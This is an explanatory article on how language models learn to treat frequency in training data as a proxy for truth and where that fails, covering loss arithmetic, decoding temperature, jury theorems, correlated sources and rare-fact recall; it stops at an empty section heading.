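# When frequency in training data stands in for truth, and where that proxy fails

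## What does it mean for frequency to stand in for truth?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage will continue. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people often use them as a source of facts. Most of the training text comes from the web, and the rest includes books, encyclopedias, academic papers and computer code. It mixes true statements with errors, jokes, adverts and fiction, and nothing in it marks which is which. But many statements in it are repeated. If ten thousand pages give the boiling point of water at sea level as 100 °C and a handful give some other number, a model trained to predict those pages will learn to write 100 °C because that answer is more frequent, without anyone having labelled it correct.

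In this sense, frequency stands in for truth. The substitution works surprisingly often, partly because people who make mistakes tend to make different ones. It also fails, but the failures are fairly predictable if we identify exactly what is frequent.

### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts the training text, or corpus, into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives stretches of text from across the whole corpus and, for each one, assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for". Its simplified model has only four candidates, and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

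Training then compares this forecast with the token the author actually wrote and computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the text continues with "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the penalty is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, very slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and the process repeats.

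This procedure does not measure whether text is true. If the model predicts the words of a page well, its loss on that page is low, whether the page argues that the Earth is flat or explains astronomy. Jurafsky and Martin likewise note that pretraining has no way to enforce that generated text is correct.

### A hundred documents that disagree

Suppose that 100 documents in the corpus answer the same question, 70 of them with answer A and 30 with answer B. To keep the arithmetic clean, suppose also that each answer is a single token and that the words leading up to it are identical every time. The model then has no way of telling the two groups apart in advance. It must settle on one probability *q* for A, leaving 1 − *q* for B, and its average penalty over the hundred documents is

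*L*(*q*) = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

An even split, *q* = 0.5, gives a loss of 0.693. Moving to *q* = 0.9 raises the loss to 0.765, because it falls slightly on the 70 documents and rises a lot on the 30. At *q* = 0.99 the loss is 1.389, and at *q* = 1 it is infinite, because 30 documents contain something the model gave zero probability. Setting the derivative, −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), to zero gives *q* = 0.7, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.611.

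The 70% in this example is the *answer share* of A, meaning the fraction of training documents answering the question that give A as the answer. An ideal learner's probabilities equal the answer shares, however many answers there are. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) sets out the general case, in which only the corpus's own distribution of next words minimises the loss. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves the version for a finite dataset, where the best forecast in a given context is the histogram of what followed that context.

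Real documents word their answers in many ways and real models have limited capacity, so models may not follow the ideal exactly. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that came with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the incorrect solutions all followed one consistent false rule and were as common as the correct ones, the models gave the two roughly equal probability, so being correct gave no advantage. When the false solutions made up 60% of the total, the models favoured them in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they favoured them in 90%. When the errors followed no rule, the models gave them slightly less probability than their frequency would predict. At 86 million parameters, the largest size in the main experiments, the correct solution received 59% of the probability, where pure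 matching predicts 50%. Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models, which are far larger.

The split is visible inside a network too. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained existing models on biographies of invented people. Some of these people had two biographies that disagreed on one detail, such as the person's university. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, uncertainty about the answer fell through the middle layers, then rose in the last eight as probability moved onto the rival answer. In a copy trained on only one biography per person, uncertainty kept falling toward zero.

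For larger pretrained models the best evidence is indirect. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, put each question to a model many times and recorded how often its most common answer came up. Across a set of questions, that share matched accuracy well. When about 70% of the replies agreed, the agreed answer was right about 70% of the time. Their explanation is a version of the arithmetic above. A model that put 70% on answers that were right only 60% of the time could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. But the match holds on average, so a model's confidence can match its accuracy across a whole trivia set even if the model is confidently wrong on a question where most pages are wrong.

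### From probabilities to an answer

Generating a reply requires picking tokens from the list of probabilities. Ordinary sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. A setting called temperature, usually written τ, gives options between the two. It raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. Low temperatures increase the most likely token's lead, as the 70–30 example shows.

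| Setting | Replies giving A | Replies giving B |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 1 (ordinary sampling) | 70% | 30% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Temperature 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

Now suppose that B is true. Ordinary sampling produces it in about three replies out of ten. Greedy decoding never produces it, and still wouldn't if the documents had split 51 to 49 against it. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) shows that low-temperature sampling amounts to a majority vote among the sources in the training data, which cancels errors that differ from source to source but reinforces an error that most of them share. Many systems also discard the least likely options before sampling, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that the correct answer to an obscure question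 is often among those discarded.

### Coverage, answer share and the world

The 100 in the example is the question's *coverage*, the number of training documents that bear on the fact. Coverage makes no difference to the ideal learner, since seven documents out of ten yield the same probability as 700,000 out of a million. It matters a great deal for a real model, because each document shifts the parameters only slightly and later text can undo the shift. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small open models and counted, for each question, the training documents that contained the answer. Accuracy more than doubled between the rarest answers and the most frequent ones, except in a smaller model, where it didn't rise, perhaps because that model lacked the capacity to memorise facts at all.

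How often people write about something doesn't measure how often it happens. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with mentions of them in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of those deaths and 7% of the mentions. Homicide and terrorism accounted for more than half of the mentions, although terrorism killed 16 people that year. This mismatch is called reporting bias.

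All those articles may be accurate. A document that answers "what do most Americans die of?" will probably name heart disease, so a model can answer correctly from the answer share. The problem arises when no document states the rate and the model has to infer it from the stories alone.

### Where the substitute fails

A private person's birthday may appear on only one web page. If that page is correct, the true date has an answer share of 100%, but the proxy still fails because coverage is too low. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Researchers call facts like this one, which each appear in only a few documents, the long tail.

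Lifts, on the other hand, are so familiar that hardly anybody writes down that they nearly always work. A lift that sticks between floors gets a complaint and possibly a news story, so a tally of lift stories would suggest that lifts mostly break. The text about lifts therefore has two problems: little of it states the plain fact, and the rest misrepresents how often lifts work.

Popular misconceptions usually have ample coverage. Many pages, for example, discuss whether hair grows back thicker after shaving (it does not). The answer share fails if more of those pages repeat the belief than correct it. That may not be the case for a famous myth, because debunking articles count too and may well be in the majority. When a model does give the false answer because people often write it, the result is an *imitative falsehood*, the kind of error that the benchmark TruthfulQA was designed to measure.

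A model can also go wrong by favouring claims that sound true, even when it isn't relying on how often each answer to the particular question appeared in training. For example, a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, which is correct but sounds absurd. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test built on such claims. The prompt gave only obvious truths and obvious falsehoods as examples, and the model then had to judge surprising truths and common misconceptions. During pretraining, the model jumped back and forth between favouring what was true and favouring what sounded true, so its performance did not improve steadily.

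The last case is the *minority-correct claim*, a true claim that most sources reject or ignore. In the early 1980s, most medical writers blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Two doctors in Australia, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, blamed a bacterium, and for most ulcers of the time they were right. A model trained on the medical library of 1984 would have had plenty of documents about ulcers, but the wrong cause would have had by far the largest answer share. A reader can avoid the shaving error by trusting dermatologists over magazines, but trusting expert sources would not have helped with ulcers because the medical textbooks also gave the wrong cause.

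### What a 2026 assistant adds

All of this describes a model that has only been pretrained. Today's assistants have had further training and can draw on more when they answer a question.

Post-training is the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of instructions paired with good responses. They then use rewards to make preferred or verified responses more likely. Since developers choose the examples and the rewards, they can favour a correct answer over a common one. Post-training has a large effect on a model's habits. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 requests for a one-word answer. When asked to name a tree, they said "oak" 95% of the time. Across all the requests, the top answer made up 63% of replies on average, compared with the 12% expected if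 the same answers were drawn in proportion to each word's frequency in general text. In open models with published intermediate stages, supervised fine-tuning accounted for the largest step toward these shared answers. The requests have no wrong answers, though, and how often "oak" appears in English is not the same as how often people say it when asked to name a tree. The census is therefore stronger evidence against models copying word frequencies than against their matching how often people give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues address that second possibility more directly, finding that post-training with rewards systematically broke the link between an answer's share of a model's replies and its accuracy.

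Thinking is text that a model generates for itself before its final answer. It can help with plain facts because a model may store a fact in its parameters (*encoding*) but be unable to produce it when asked (a failure of *recall*). Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested both with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts when given the original passage leading up to the missing name. Without thinking, they still could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of the facts. Across the models tested, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but could not be recalled directly. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, traced part of the benefit to extra computation alone. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with repetitions of "Let me think." raised its accuracy on hard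 factual questions to 26.2%, from 20.6% with no thinking. Another part came from recalling related facts before answering, though inventing a fact at this stage makes a wrong answer more likely. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding correct answers during training also taught models to recall more of what they already stored. All these experiments used questions with one settled answer. They show that thinking can make up for weak coverage in training data, but not how it affects a model's answers when a falsehood is popular.

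Retrieval fetches documents at question time, usually through a search engine, and places them in the model's input. One good page can then supply a fact that the training corpus barely mentioned. But in the *NanoKnow* experiments, accuracy rose with an answer's frequency in the training corpus even when the model was given supporting documents. Fetched documents can also disagree, just as training documents do. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted two contradictory answers in one text and asked about it. With texts of about 1,000 words, almost every reply gave one answer and left out the other. The prompt had asked for only a name, but when the researchers dropped that instruction in some of the tests, most replies still did not mention the contradiction.

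## Why does the most frequent answer so often turn out to be true?

Most training documents were written by people who were trying to get things right and had some chance of succeeding. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how reliable a vote among such people would be. His result, the Condorcet jury theorem, is still the simplest argument for trusting the most common answer.

### Condorcet's jury

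Suppose a group has to choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member picks the correct one with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half. Their errors are independent, so one member's error doesn't make another's more or less likely. As the group grows (with its size kept odd to avoid ties), the probability that the majority is correct rises and approaches 1.

Take 11 judges who are each right 60% of the time. A correct majority needs at least six correct votes, and the probability of getting them is

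Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(11−*k*), summed from *k* = 6 to 11, which is about 0.753.

So the group is right about 75% of the time, although no member is right more than 60% of the time. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, report that this rises to 93% for 51 judges and 98% for 101. It rises because, by the law of large numbers, the fraction of correct votes settles near 60% as the group grows, which is well above one half. The margin is much thinner when judges are right only 51% of the time, and even 1,001 of them produce a correct majority only 74% of the time. If *p* is below one half, a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

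### Winning without a majority

Most questions have more than two possible answers, which makes it easier for the correct one to be the most frequent. List and Goodin prove that when voters choose among several options, the correct one doesn't need a majority to win, as long as each voter is more likely to choose it than to choose any particular wrong option. In one of their examples, voters pick the right answer 30% of the time and four wrong answers 20%, 20%, 20% and 10% of the time. Although each voter is usually wrong, the right answer gets the most votes in 36% of elections with 11 voters and 98% with 301.

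The correct answer's lead grows as errors are spread across more wrong answers. Imagine 1,000 documents that answer a question, of which 300 are correct. If the other 700 are split evenly among twenty wrong answers, each wrong answer appears in 35 documents, and the correct answer outnumbers each of them by more than eight to one. If all 700 make the same mistake, that mistake outnumbers the correct answer by more than two to one. A model that has learned these answer shares exactly would reply as follows.

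| Setting | True replies, errors scattered over twenty answers | True replies, one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 79% | 16% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

The same proportion of people can answer two questions correctly while their errors are spread differently. People who forget somebody's phone number will produce all sorts of wrong numbers, but people who don't know the capital of Australia mostly say Sydney. Whether the correct answer is the most frequent one therefore depends on how the errors are spread as well as how many there are. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), which proposes a framework for combining many small language models, makes the same point about votes among models on open-ended questions.

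### Chess players and simulated experts

Zhang and colleagues tested the majority-vote effect of low temperature in chess. They trained 50-million-parameter models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, each limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data did not include the board, the rules or anyone's rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. They surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures.

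The accompanying proofs show why temperature matters. If every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position, an ideal learner's probabilities are the average of the players' probabilities, so the expected quality of its moves is the average of theirs and can't exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature makes the learner favor the most popular moves, so it can outperform the best player if those moves are better on the whole than that player's. Zhang and colleagues prove that this condition holds for a single expert who makes mistakes at random, and for several experts who each know one part of the subject and guess elsewhere.

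Weak players often play sensibly for many moves and then blunder. If they blunder in different ways, the good move can still be the most common one in a position where each of them tends to go wrong. Consistent with this, lowering the temperature improved the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. In common positions, moves varied less in the data with the higher rating cap, so a vote had less variation to cancel. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1500-rated player does not play like a noisy 2000-rated one. Presumably, 1500-rated players share weaknesses. The researchers also caution that removing errors is different from finding ideas that no expert could have had.

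Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to factual knowledge in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partial and partly wrong knowledge of them, and trained GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. In the simplest case, which they call skill denoising, each expert had 20% of the facts right and drew the rest at random. With 100 experts and greedy decoding, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, but with ordinary sampling its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

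However, non-experts often share misconceptions, and a vote can't cancel those. Abreu and colleagues describe a second mechanism, skill selection, which works when people write mostly about what they know. If 70% of people hold the same false belief about contract law, but the other 30% know the truth and each write two and a half times as much on the subject, the true answer still appears more often. In the simulations, models reached near-perfect accuracy from experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own fields. But the experts' mistakes in this experiment also appear to have been random substitutions, so it shows that specialisation helps, but not that it overcomes a misconception shared by everyone outside the field.

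The researchers call their last case skill generalisation. One expert might know which town a woman was born in and another which country the town is in, but no document connects the woman to the country, so the training data has no answer frequencies for the model to match. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names and relations occur together. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60%.

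### When the judges share their evidence

Condorcet's judges make their mistakes independently, but people who write about the same subject usually don't. Their mistakes can be linked even if they don't copy one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of jurors who hear the same witnesses. A convincing liar will tend to mislead them all, even if they vote in secret and never discuss the case. In the entry's more realistic version of the theorem, adding jurors still helps, but the group's accuracy approaches a limit below 100%: the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way.

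Statisticians have a standard way to measure the loss. Let *n* reports each have variance *v*, and let *r* be the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of their average is then *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. If the reports were independent, it would be *v*/*n*. Asking how many independent reports would have the same variance gives the *effective number* of reports:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

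With *r* = 0.1, ten reports are worth 5.3 independent ones and a thousand are worth 9.9. However many reports are added, together they are never worth more than 1/*r* independent ones, which here is ten. The idea goes back at least to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which showed that dependent sources provide as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

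However, putting the effective number into Condorcet's theorem does not reliably tell us how often the majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows this with a crowd that sometimes copies a single opinion and otherwise judges independently. The table applies that case, and a less favorable one, to 1,001 judges who are each right 60% of the time. The correlation is 0.1 in both dependent cases.

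| How the judges depend on one another | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| They are independent | almost 100% |
| On one question in ten they all copy a single judge; otherwise they are independent | 96% |
| On half the questions shared evidence raises each judge's accuracy to 75.5%; on the other half it lowers it to 44.5% | 50% |

Both dependent crowds have an effective number of about ten, and about ten independent judges of this quality would be right about three times in four. Yet one crowd does far better than that, and the other does worse than a single judge. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule behind the last row: as a crowd grows, it goes wrong on the questions where what its members have in common pushes their accuracy below one half. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), which reviews research on correlated voting, concludes that a single number can't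 describe the effect of correlation without further assumptions.

For training data, then, a low average correlation between pages offers little comfort about any particular question. Writers may be almost independent on most subjects and still share one bad source on this one. (Polling several language models has a similar weakness, because their errors are correlated too.)

### Does a copied belief count as evidence?

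Philosophers have debated a related question about how much an outsider should count the number of experts on each side of a disagreement. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Goldman calls these followers non-discriminating because they would have accepted the guru's claim just as readily if it had been false. Their agreement therefore adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

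Suppose you think two answers are equally likely, and someone who is right 60% of the time endorses one of them. The probability of that answer rises from 50% to 60%. If a second, independent judge of the same quality agrees, it rises to 69%, and if ten such judges in total agree, it reaches 98%. People who always repeat the first judge add no evidence, so even ten thousand of them would leave the probability at 60%.

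The principle that extra opinions count only to the extent that they are independent has wide support. Adam Elga and Thomas Kelly both accept it, though they take opposite sides on how far people should defer to those who disagree with them. Coady rejects it in *When experts disagree*, arguing that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Coady still agrees that simply counting experts is often a bad idea. Jennifer Lackey replied in 2013 that it is difficult even to say what kind of dependence would make an additional believer irrelevant.

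A small change to the example shows why that is difficult. Suppose a follower never forms an opinion without the leader but does some checking before repeating one, and so passes on 90% of the leader's true claims and 60% of the false ones. This follower is 1.5 times as likely to repeat a claim if it is true as if it is false. The ratio is the same for an independent judge who is right 60% of the time (0.6 divided by 0.4), so the follower's agreement is equally strong evidence, despite the copying. Goldman's argument works for followers who do no checking, but it doesn't show that everyone who got a belief from someone else can be ignored.

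An encyclopedia editor who checks a claim before repeating it adds some evidence that it is true, but a site that automatically republishes press releases adds none. The training loss has no term for this difference. Each copy that remains in the corpus counts as another document, so a claim posted on a thousand pages counts a thousand times toward its answer share.

### Random errors and consistent errors in training

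Jury theorems are about counting votes, and a neural network might do something other than count. Krestnikov designed the mathematics experiments described earlier to test whether training favours correct answers more than their frequency would predict. The main corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, so a solution might simplify 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15. In the other, the wrong solutions applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) to *ab* + *c*.

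Researchers usually test for such a preference by checking whether a model gives more probability to the correct answer than to one wrong answer. But scattered errors make this test too easy. A model might give half its probability to the correct solution and divide the other half equally among twelve possible errors. The correct solution would then beat each error by twelve to one, although the model was only reproducing the frequencies in its training data. Krestnikov instead compared the correct solution with all the errors that the program generating the corpus could have produced, taken together:

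share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + the sum of *P*(wrong) over all possible errors).

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

The 59% mentioned earlier is this share for 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors, and a differently constructed corpus gave 59.4%. In the usual pairwise test, the same models preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of cases, which overstated their margin above 50% roughly fourfold. On the main corpus, smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution. Their shares fell well below 50%, partly because they spread probability over errors that had never appeared in training.

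With one consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the model's size. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to length, because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter and shorter text tends to receive more probability. When the two solutions were equally long, the correct one's share was 49.3% in the largest models. The models also showed no preference for original Wikipedia paragraphs over versions in which Krestnikov had made the same replacements throughout, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo".

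Krestnikov also trained 86-million-parameter models on corpora with two or four random errors for each correct solution.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share expected from frequency alone | Share of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

(The first figure is below 59.0% because these runs kept some problems that the main test excluded.) The correct solution's advantage over its expected share seems to grow from 6 to 16 percentage points, but it grows less when the compared solutions are all the same length. Krestnikov therefore claims only that the advantage doesn't shrink as errors multiply.

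The benefit is larger when a model has to produce an answer, because the wrong answers split the remaining probability among themselves, which can be enough to put the correct answer first. Under greedy decoding, 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a consistent false rule.

Krestnikov first explained the preference by compression. A model can store a correct rule in little space and apply it to every problem, whereas it has to memorise random errors one at a time. A consistent false rule takes about as little space as a true one, which would explain why training doesn't filter it out. If this were right, making the false rules harder to store should increase the advantage of the correct solution. Krestnikov tested this by using several false rules at once, and by giving a single false rule a longer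 table of numbers to store. The pairwise measures rose by 32 and 16 percentage points, but the share measured against all possible errors stayed flat or fell. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim, although the paper's title still refers to compression. In the second experiment, a very simple false rule spoiled only the first multiplication in each solution. It left the correct solution with 55.6% even though the rule was perfectly consistent, and this result remains unexplained.

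A further control suggests that the correct solution's share depends on whether the model can predict the error. The generator introduced errors by adding one of ten fixed numbers to a product, so the wrong answers varied from problem to problem. In one condition, a single digit visible in the problem determined which number it added, a pattern a model could learn. For models with 474 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 54.9% when the generator picked errors at random and 43.4% when the digit determined them. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49%. When it depended on every number in the problem, the models never learned the pattern and the share was 54.8%. The difference between random errors and errors set by one digit persisted in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

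The correct solution still held 65.1% of the probability when compared with only the wrong answer determined by the digit, so the 43.4% doesn't mean that the models preferred the false answers. A model that was unsure of its arithmetic could also fall below 50%. But the result does make "scattered" a stricter condition than it first appears, because errors can differ from one question to the next and still follow a pattern that a model learns. A conspiracy theory may produce errors like this, since its answers vary across questions but are predictable, though Krestnikov did not test anything like that.

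### Falsehoods that appear together

Conspiracy theories are predictable, which might also help a model recognise them. A page that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) call this the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. If so, a model can predict text better by tracking whether the current document has been accurate so far.

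The researchers looked for evidence in MAVEN-FACT, a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled how certain each mentioned event was. Among the mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". Two mentions from the same article were both certain-false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. The certain-false rate also varied between articles 23% more than expected by chance. This evidence is rather indirect because the labels apply to events, not claims. For example, an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place contains a certain-false event but no false statement.

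The researchers then built a small artificial language to test whether such clustering is enough to make a model represent truth. Each sequence had the form *x y x′ y′*, where *x* and *x′* were subjects, such as France and Churchill, and *y* and *y′* were their attributes, such as a capital and a nationality. In most sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that detects that *y* is wrong can therefore stop expecting the correct *y′*. If there are very many possible attributes, this saves one bit per prediction when half the sequences are false, but only about 0.08 bits when 1% are.

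Even when only 1% of sequences were false, the models learned to distinguish them from true ones. They memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches, and at first predicted them even after a false statement. At around 7,500 batches, a *linear truth encoding* appeared abruptly, meaning that true and false sequences could be separated by comparing a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network with a threshold. At about the same time, the models became less confident of the correct *y′* when *y* had been wrong.

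The researchers traced how this works in a simplified version of the network. The network compares the attribute it has memorised for *x* with the one in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel out, leaving a smaller total signal. A later step rescales the total to a fixed size, which amplifies what remains, including the prediction for *y′*. The network therefore predicts *y′* more confidently after a true statement than after a false one.

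Llama 3 8B, an open model trained on ordinary text, behaved similarly. Ravfogel and colleagues asked it to complete sentences about which languages people speak. The correct completion was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear classifier on the model's activations separated true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy, and pushing the activations in the "true" direction tended to raise the probability of the correct completion, even after false sentences. The researchers tested pretrained models on only this kind of fact, and they present their mechanism as just one possible origin of such encodings of truth.

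A signal like this could help a model discount a page whose other claims conflict with most of its training data. But in the artificial language, the "correct" attribute was the one that appeared most often with its subject, so a feature learned this way tracks agreement with the majority of the training data. In a model trained on the medical literature of 1984, it would probably have marked Marshall and Warren's claim about the bacterium as false.

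## How well do models know facts that are rarely written down?

The majority view in the training documents can help a model only if enough documents address the question. For a fact that is rarely written down, there may be a dozen such documents, or only one. Researchers first measured the effect of such low coverage on a large scale in models that are now several generations old, and newer experiments have changed the explanation for their results.

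### Counting the documents behind a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) used entity linking to look for documents that answer trivia questions. Entity linking software finds the people, places and things that a text mentions and matches each one to a database entry. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. Searching for the question's wording would miss most of the documents that answer it, because people state the same fact in many ways.

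Counting the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer gives only a rough measure of how often a fact is written down. The researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. Looking for both names was still important, because when fewer than five documents contained both, the number mentioning either one alone did not predict whether models would answer correctly. This means a famous subject doesn't help much if the particular fact is rarely written down.

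BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions that had around ten relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

The rare questions don't seem to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people did on a similar set of questions, and people were most accurate on those with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models. The people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so this doesn't compare human memory with a model's.

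To test whether relevant documents cause higher accuracy, the researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. For the second run, they chose 100 questions from each range of relevant document counts and deleted every document relevant to those questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those that had few, because the original model mostly couldn't answer them either.

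Accuracy on rare questions grew with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of percentage points. Extrapolating from this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that competitive accuracy on rare facts could require a model with around a quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters. For BLOOM models and questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the estimate was more than 10¹⁸. They also doubted that collecting more text would help much, because five separately assembled corpora covered the same trivia facts well and the same ones badly.

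### How size makes up for rarity

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy and health, with over eight million works each in the OpenAlex catalogue, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. A verification service compared the 8,913 references with real publications, and a language model judged whether they were relevant. Each reference received a score from 0 to 1, with wrong details counting against it. (Smith co-founded the verification service. The other researchers compared it with human raters, and the two agreed 94.4% of the time.)

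The formula is based on a theory that a network stores each fact as a direction in a space with many dimensions. If there are more facts than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so recalling one fact also slightly activates others. Researchers call this crowded storage *superposition*. Two random directions in a space of *N* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000.

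This overlap is the noise. The signal is how strongly training has stored the fact, which increases with the number of times the fact appeared. In the simplest version of the theory, a model recalls a fact when

signal > 1/√*N*.

If the signal were proportional to frequency, a model with four times as many dimensions could recall facts that appeared half as often.

Smith and colleagues couldn't measure the signal or *N* directly. They assumed that the signal grows as some power of the number of works on a topic, *S*, and that *N* grows as some power of the number of parameters, *P*. Taking the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio turns these powers into a sum, and an S-shaped function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The fitted formula, with *P* in billions, is

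quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19).

The data for this fit came from 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. All of them are dense, meaning they use every parameter to process every token. The theory gives a reason to use this shape of curve but doesn't prove that it is the right one.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and the topic of voter turnout, which has 10,283 works, the sum is 1.48 × 1.85 + 0.46 × 4.01 − 5.19, or about −0.61, and the predicted score is 0.35. The same calculation gives the following scores for other sizes and topics.

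| Topic and number of works | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change (1,222,665) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Voter turnout (10,283) | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas (32) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The slopes imply that a model needs about twice as many parameters (10^(0.46/1.48) ≈ 2) to get the same score on a topic with a tenth as many works.

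Actual scores vary widely around these predictions. The formula explains about 60% of the variation (*R*² = 0.599), including 42 percentage points explained by model size alone. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 on average and Qwen3 8B, with thinking turned off, scored 0.05, although they are the same size and answered the same questions.

The test also makes broad topics easier for a reason that has little to do with how well models store facts. Each model chose which references to give, so on climate change it could pick ten famous papers. Citation counts are better evidence of how well models know individual facts. The real references that Llama 3.1 8B produced had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model could recall less prominent papers.

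When a small model couldn't recall a reference, it often substituted something common. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B listed a first author called Smith on all 24 topics.

Even very large models do much worse on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters. (The rounded coefficients above give 33 trillion.)

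### Newer models of the same size know no more

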